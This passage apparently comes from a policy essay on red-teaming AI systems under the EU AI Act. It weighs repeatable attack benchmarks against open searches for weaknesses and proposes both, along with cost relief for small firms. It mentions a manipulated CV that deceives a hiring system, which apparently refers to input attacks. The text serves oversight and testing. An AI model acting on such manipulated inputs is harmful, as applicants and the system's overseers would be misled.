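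Chouldechova and colleagues take a position between these two. They want precise definitions whenever someone compares success rates, but accept that some red-teaming exists only to find examples of failure and should not produce a number. This seems right for the AI Act as well. It would be a mistake to use a test designed for comparison in place of a search for weaknesses, or to reject a serious weakness because the search that found it was not repeatable, since an inspector can usually repeat the attack itself.

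An authority could therefore ask for both a fixed set of attacks, repeated after each update to show whether old weaknesses had returned, and a fresh campaign by skilled testers to look for new ones. The campaign would follow a protocol that let a reader judge how hard the testers tried. A frontier laboratory can pay for many such campaigns, while a ten-person software firm may struggle to pay for one. The Act's demand for an appropriate level of security gives authorities some room to ask less of the small firm, but an applicant who loses an interview to a manipulated CV is harmed just as much when the supplier is small.
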